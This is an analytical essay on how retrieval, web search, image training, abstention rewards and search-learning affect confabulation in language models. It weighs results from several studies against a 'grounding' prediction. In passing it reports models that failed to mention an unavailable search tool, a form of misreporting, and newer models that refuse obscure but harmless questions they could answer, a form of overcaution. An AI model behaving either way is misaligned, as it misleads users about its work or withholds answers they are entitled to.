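To stop a chatbot from inventing a stranger's birthday, developers can give it a page that states the date, train it on more facts or on photographs, or reward it for admitting that it doesn't know. According to the grounding prediction, links to the world should reduce confabulation more than additional text does. The prediction is hard to test because most interventions add more than one thing.

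| Intervention | Adds text? | Adds a link to the world? | Changes the incentive to answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieving documents | Yes | Only through the people who write and maintain them | No |
| Training on captioned images | Yes, the captions | Yes | No |
| Training on checked answers | Yes | Only through the people who checked them | Sometimes |
| Rewarding abstention | Hardly any | No | Yes |

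If confabulation falls after image training, the cause may be the captions rather than the images. Feedback may reduce confabulation just by making the model answer less often, without adding to its knowledge.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval means finding documents that bear on a question and placing them in the prompt. A common version has four steps:

1. Software cuts a collection of documents into passages, and a separate network converts each passage into a list of numbers, *d*. Passages about similar things get similar lists.
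2. The same network converts the question into a list, *q*.
3. The software scores each passage by its cosine similarity to the question, *q*·*d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖), where ‖*q*‖ is the length of *q*. If *q* = (3, 4), a passage with *d* = (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96 and one with *d* = (4, −3) scores 0.
4. The software pastes the best passages above the question, and the model continues the text with an answer.

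Retrieval can fail because the search misses the right page or because the model misreads it. Suppose a search finds a page with the right birthday 80% of the time, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time with that page and 5% of the time without it. The model will be right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the time. Of the remaining 23 percentage points, 19 come from failed searches and 4 from misreading a page that had the answer.

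With web search, the model usually writes its own queries and can search again after reading the results.

### Looking up text from a model's own training

Retrieval can help even when it returns only text the model was trained on. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) let Pythia 12B, a text-only base model whose training text is public, look up passages from that text. They asked it 11,266 trivia questions. For 10,672 of them, another model had found a training document with enough information to answer the question. An ideal system would answer those and abstain on the other 594.

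The precision and recall that Kusuma and colleagues report imply the following shares of all the questions:

| Setup | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, with an invitation to say "I don't know" | 30% | 68% | 2% |
| Trained on answers and abstentions | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| The same, then trained to prefer good replies to bad ones | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Retrieval only | 39% | 61% | 0% |
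| Retrieval and a check that the passage is sufficient | 41% | 41% | 17% |
| Retrieval, the check, and training to answer from passages | 52% | 31% | 17% |

The marking is strict. An answer counts as wrong unless it exactly matches an accepted one, so the table overstates confabulation.

Retrieval alone improved accuracy about as much as training on nearly 38,000 questions. The retrieved passages were all from Pythia's training data and gave it no new contact with the world, so the gain must have come from making learned text easier to use. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. Retrieval also helped substantially on questions with few related documents in the training data, where the frequency account predicts the most errors.

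The check instead turned many wrong answers into abstentions and hardly raised the number of correct ones. It also made the system decline at least 1,300 questions whose answers were in its training text, usually because the search had not found a good enough passage. Training Pythia to answer from passages then raised the number of correct answers.

Training on abstentions without retrieval barely changed how often the model abstained. One likely reason is that 95% of the training questions had answers, so a model could do well in training by always answering.

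Kusuma and colleagues also gave the full system an ideal document for each answerable question. It did better with documents from Pythia's training text than with those supplied by the makers of the trivia test, scoring 68.3 against 60.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall. They conclude that familiar text helps more. That may be right, but they had selected the familiar documents because a model judged them sufficient, and they had trained the system to answer from such documents.

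### The same models with and without web search

Web search gives a model text it may never have seen. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) compared two models with and without web search on questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and in all but the programming tasks the models had to cite sources for factual claims. An automatic judge then retrieved and read the sources, including full papers where it could.

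| Unsupported claims | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming (responses with an error) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

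Search roughly halved the average confabulation rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose for GPT-5.2 on law and for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

These figures are not rates of confabulation, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as unsupported. The questions were also deliberately hard. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, so some of the remaining errors may be the judge's.

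Search mostly stopped models from inventing sources. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of unsupported claims fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. A typical remaining error cites a real paper and misreports it. For example, one claim said that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covered "time-sensitive knowledge", although its creators required answers that would not change over time.

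Fan and colleagues give two reasons for such errors. The models could not open PDF files from the search results, so they often had to describe papers they had not read. Paper titles also appear on many web pages, while the details usually appear only in the paper itself. The second reason applies the frequency account to parts of a document.

Text in the prompt can also cause errors. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later ones, because the model's own mistakes had become part of the text it was continuing. On the legal questions, reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did, even though reasoning adds neither outside text nor a link to the world. Without search, its rate was 46.4% with no step-by-step reasoning and 25.7% with the most, though the decline was uneven.

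On short questions with a single answer, search leaves few errors. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with search and reasoning correctly answered 95.1% of SimpleQA, a test in which about 3% of the questions are faulty. OpenAI reports that o3 did better with browsing than without, both on SimpleQA and on questions about people. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) presents a cleaned-up version of the test intended for models without search, because search would hide what the models have stored.

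The FACTS benchmark tests search and memory with different questions, so the gap between the two scores does not measure the effect of search. GPT-5 scores 77.7% on the search questions and 55.8% on the questions it must answer from memory, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. In another part of the benchmark, the model must answer only from a long document in the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports a score of 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro on that part, so models can give unfaithful answers even when they have the right document.

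Models with the same access to search can also have very different error rates. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, in real ChatGPT conversations with browsing available, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

### Is a retrieved page still only form?

A retrieved page counts as more form under Bender and Koller's definitions. If the octopus in their thought experiment received an encyclopedia, it would have more text to compare but would still never have seen a coconut. On this view, retrieval's success in reducing confabulation counts against the grounding prediction.

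A defender of the prediction could reply that a well-maintained source is more than text. If France moved its capital to Lyon tomorrow, editors would change the encyclopedia within minutes, and a model with search would answer "Lyon" without further training. The answer would depend on the fact because editors had checked it and updated the entry. Floridi and colleagues also recommend curated sources, tools and verification to increase the share of a model's answers that are sound, meaning that reliable texts support them. Retrieval suits this aim because it puts some of those texts in the prompt.

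We can reasonably call a maintained source an indirect link to the world because people check it, but the same is then true of the encyclopedias, news reports and scientific papers in pretraining text, whose authors also checked their facts. The contrast between links and additional text mostly disappears, so calling the source a link doesn't make the prediction correct. Kusuma and colleagues' experiment also shows that retrieval doesn't need an up-to-date source to work, since Pythia's training text was a fixed collection that nobody was correcting.

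Comparing a maintained source with an old copy of it would not settle the matter either. Anyone would expect the maintained source to give better results on facts that have changed, because only it contains the right answer.

### A retrieval method from Lacan

Wang (2025), in *From "Hallucination" to "Suture"*, derives a retrieval method from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's theory of signs, which reworks Saussure's so that signifiers produce the signified. As Wang presents the theory, meaning slides along a chain of signifiers until something in the discourse, a "quilting point", temporarily fixes it. Without one, "apple" could mean a fruit or a technology company. Wang argues that models hallucinate when a prompt lacks quilting points or the model misplaces them.

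The method, Anchor-RAG, hides the words of a prompt one or a few at a time and has the model guess them. Where the guesses vary most, as measured by entropy, it treats the hidden word as an anchor, searches for documents about it and adds them to the prompt.

Wang has not yet shown any gains from applying Lacan's ideas. Wang promises validation in the introduction, but says in the results section that the experiments are unfinished and gives no scores.

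Even good results would not show that the Lacanian theory was needed, because looking up whatever a model is uncertain about is a natural idea without Lacan, and entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. The procedure also confuses unpredictability with ambiguity, which the theory should keep apart. If the name in "When was Adam Kalai born?" were hidden, it would be very hard for a model to predict because millions of names fit, but the name is not ambiguous. Anchor-RAG might well retrieve a useful page about Kalai, but it would do so because the name is hard to predict.

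A fair test would compare looking up the words chosen by Wang's method, the rarest words in the prompt, and words with several dictionary senses. Lacan's theory would gain some support only if looking up the words with several senses worked best.

### Photographs

Training on photographs adds the kind of link to the world that text lacks, but there is very little evidence about whether it reduces confabulation.

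One common measure counts the objects that a model invents when it describes a picture, by comparing the description with a list of things that people have labelled in the picture. This measure shows how well a model uses a picture it is given, but not whether learning from pictures made the model more accurate about carrots or birthdays. A search found no comparable recent counts for leading models. The nearest current figure is from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, where Gemini 3 Pro answered 46.1% of questions about images correctly. That score also reflects other errors, such as misidentifying something that is in the image.

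The fairest test would give text-only factual questions to two models that differed only in whether they had learned from images. A search also found no comparison of this kind. Xu and colleagues' sensory ratings come closest, but the models they compared differed in many other ways.

Unmatched comparisons show that a text-only model can do as well as one that learned from images. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. DeepSeek V3.2, which handles only text, invented 4.80% of the packages it named, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also learned from images, invented 4.77%. In Fan and colleagues' test without search, DeepSeek V3.2 made unsupported claims 75.8% of the time and GPT-5 mini, which accepts images, 75.9%. These models differ in size, data and later training, so the similar rates could hide a real effect of images.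 The package test is also a poor place to look for that effect, because photographs don't teach the names of software packages.

A proper experiment would need three models of the same size. One would learn from ordinary text, one from the same text plus captions, and one from the text, the captions and the pictures. Without the second model, we couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the pictures or from captions such as "a bunch of ripe yellow bananas". If the grounding prediction is right, the third model should confabulate less than the second, and not only on questions about colours and shapes. The frequency account also predicts that pictures would help with those questions.

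### Knowing more or answering less

Feedback can reduce false statements by teaching a model new facts or by teaching it to abstain, and many scores combine the two effects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) separates them with questions too obscure for the models to answer. It reports wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers and refusals. GPT-4.1 scored 98–99% on this measure, so when it lacked a fact it almost always made one up. GPT-5 mini and nano scored 3–4%.

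OpenAI released the two generations within four months of each other in 2025, and both accept images. Small models are also unlikely to have stored more obscure facts. The difference therefore almost certainly comes from how OpenAI trained the models to respond. It is far larger than any effect of search in Fan and colleagues' study.

When models abstain, they sometimes refuse questions they could have answered. In several model families, newer models score lower than older ones on the same questions, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attributes this partly to such refusals. Badhe and colleagues describe evidence that heavy training on instructions can make models refuse obscure but harmless questions.

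Whether a model abstains also depends on the task. In Fan and colleagues' study, GPT-5 nano made unsupported claims 85.1% of the time and GPT-5 mini 75.9%. These models decline nearly every short question they can't answer, yet they produce unsupported details when a prompt asks for a long answer with citations. If training had given them a general ability to detect gaps in their knowledge, we would expect to see it in both tasks.

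Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and some about fictitious ones. Models abstained more often on the fictitious items and gave false answers more often about the obscure ones. This roughly fits the idea that a familiar name suppresses refusal, as it seems to in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear somewhere in the training text, which is enough to prompt a guess.

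Which model looks best can depend on whether errors are counted per response or per package named. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the programming prompts. Of the five models tested, it had the lowest error rate per response (2.15%) because it recommended fewer packages, but it had the highest error rate per package named (5.02%).

Making more claims per response can also hide an improvement in accuracy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because they contained more claims. In a hypothetical case where each response contains 10 independent claims, each with a 5% chance of error, about 40% of responses contain an error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the chance falls to 4% but each response contains 12 claims,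 about 39% still do (1 − 0.96¹²).

### Learning when to search

Feedback can also teach a model to look something up instead of guessing. Access to search doesn't ensure this, and some training makes models search when they don't need to. *AdaSearch* (2025) reports that one model trained with search answered more questions correctly than a version trained without it, but searched every time, even for facts it could have recalled.

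*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tested different versions of Qwen2.5 on 200 questions that the model had failed in all five attempts from memory, and counted how often each version gave a wrong answer.

| Version of Qwen2.5 | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | 62% | 68% |
| Optional tools | 41% | 50% |
| Tools, with one reward for the whole attempt | 24% | 32% |
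| Tools, with separate credit for each part of the attempt | 9% | 14% |

The last two versions had the same tools and training data. They were meant to differ only in how training assigned credit, and that change cut wrong answers from 24% to 9% in the larger model. The researchers selected questions that the model could not answer from memory, which is where search is most useful. The results also don't show how many of the avoided errors became correct answers rather than abstentions.

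A model with a search tool can confabulate about the search itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task requires search but the tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI also found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations where users had reported mistakes by earlier models.

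### Making room for rare facts

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) try to add knowledge to the model rather than teach it to abstain. They attribute false answers to common facts crowding out rare ones, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on displacement. Suppose a training text says 1,000 times that brand A's shoes are red and once that brand B's are blue. A model that ignores the brand and always predicts "red" will be right 1,000 times out of 1,001, so training does little to make it learn the exception.

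Their method first collects the wrong answers that a base model favours for each type of question. Then, using only text, it trains the model to prefer the right answer over five of these wrong ones and, at the same time, to predict the right answer as it would ordinary text.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on EntityQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

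| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer is correct | 16.4% | 28.2% |
| Correct answer is among 50 candidates | 44.5% | 56.2% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 20.5% | 31.5% |
| Probability of the correct answer, if it is a candidate | 7.9% | 23.2% |

Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 point if the right answer is the model's first candidate, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. All four measures improved. Before training, the right answer was among the candidates nearly three times as often as it came first, which suggests the model had learned some of these facts but ranked common wrong answers above them. Some of the correct answers among the candidates must be luck, though, since 50 guesses will often include the right country.

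The main doubt is whether the model learned anything beyond the answers it saw. Liu and colleagues describe training and testing on the same question sets, and don't mention holding out any questions for the test. If they held none out, the rise from 16.4% to 28.2% shows that the model memorised some of the answers, not that it became more reliable in general. They also give three different sizes for EntityQuestions: 17,000, about 175,000 and 1.75 million.

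On another set, PopQA, Qwen3-4B scored 13.1% before training. Training only on the preference for right answers lowered this to 9.7%, training only on the right answers as text raised it to 30.0%, and combining the two, as the full method does, raised it to 37.7%. Most of the gain thus came from more text about rare facts, as the frequency account would predict.

The model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%, although Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in other abilities. Its score fell by almost 3 points on one set of maths problems and rose by about as much on another. The prompts gave it no option to abstain, so even after training it presumably gave false answers to about 72% of the EntityQuestions.

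### How far the interventions can be ranked

These methods can be ranked only within experiments that used the same model and questions. For Pythia, retrieval alone and training on answers worked about equally well, and retrieval with a sufficiency check and a trained reader worked much better than either. For Qwen2.5, training the model to decide when to search reduced wrong answers more than giving it optional access to search. In both cases, the error rate was lowest when the method supplied relevant text and also changed how the model responded to it.

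PretrainRL cannot be included in this ranking because it used different models and questions and apparently tested the models on facts from their training. Image training cannot be ranked either without a matched comparison. The grounding prediction therefore remains untested in its most direct form. It now has a demanding standard to meet, because text that a model has already seen can reduce its false answers, and so can changing what its training rewards.
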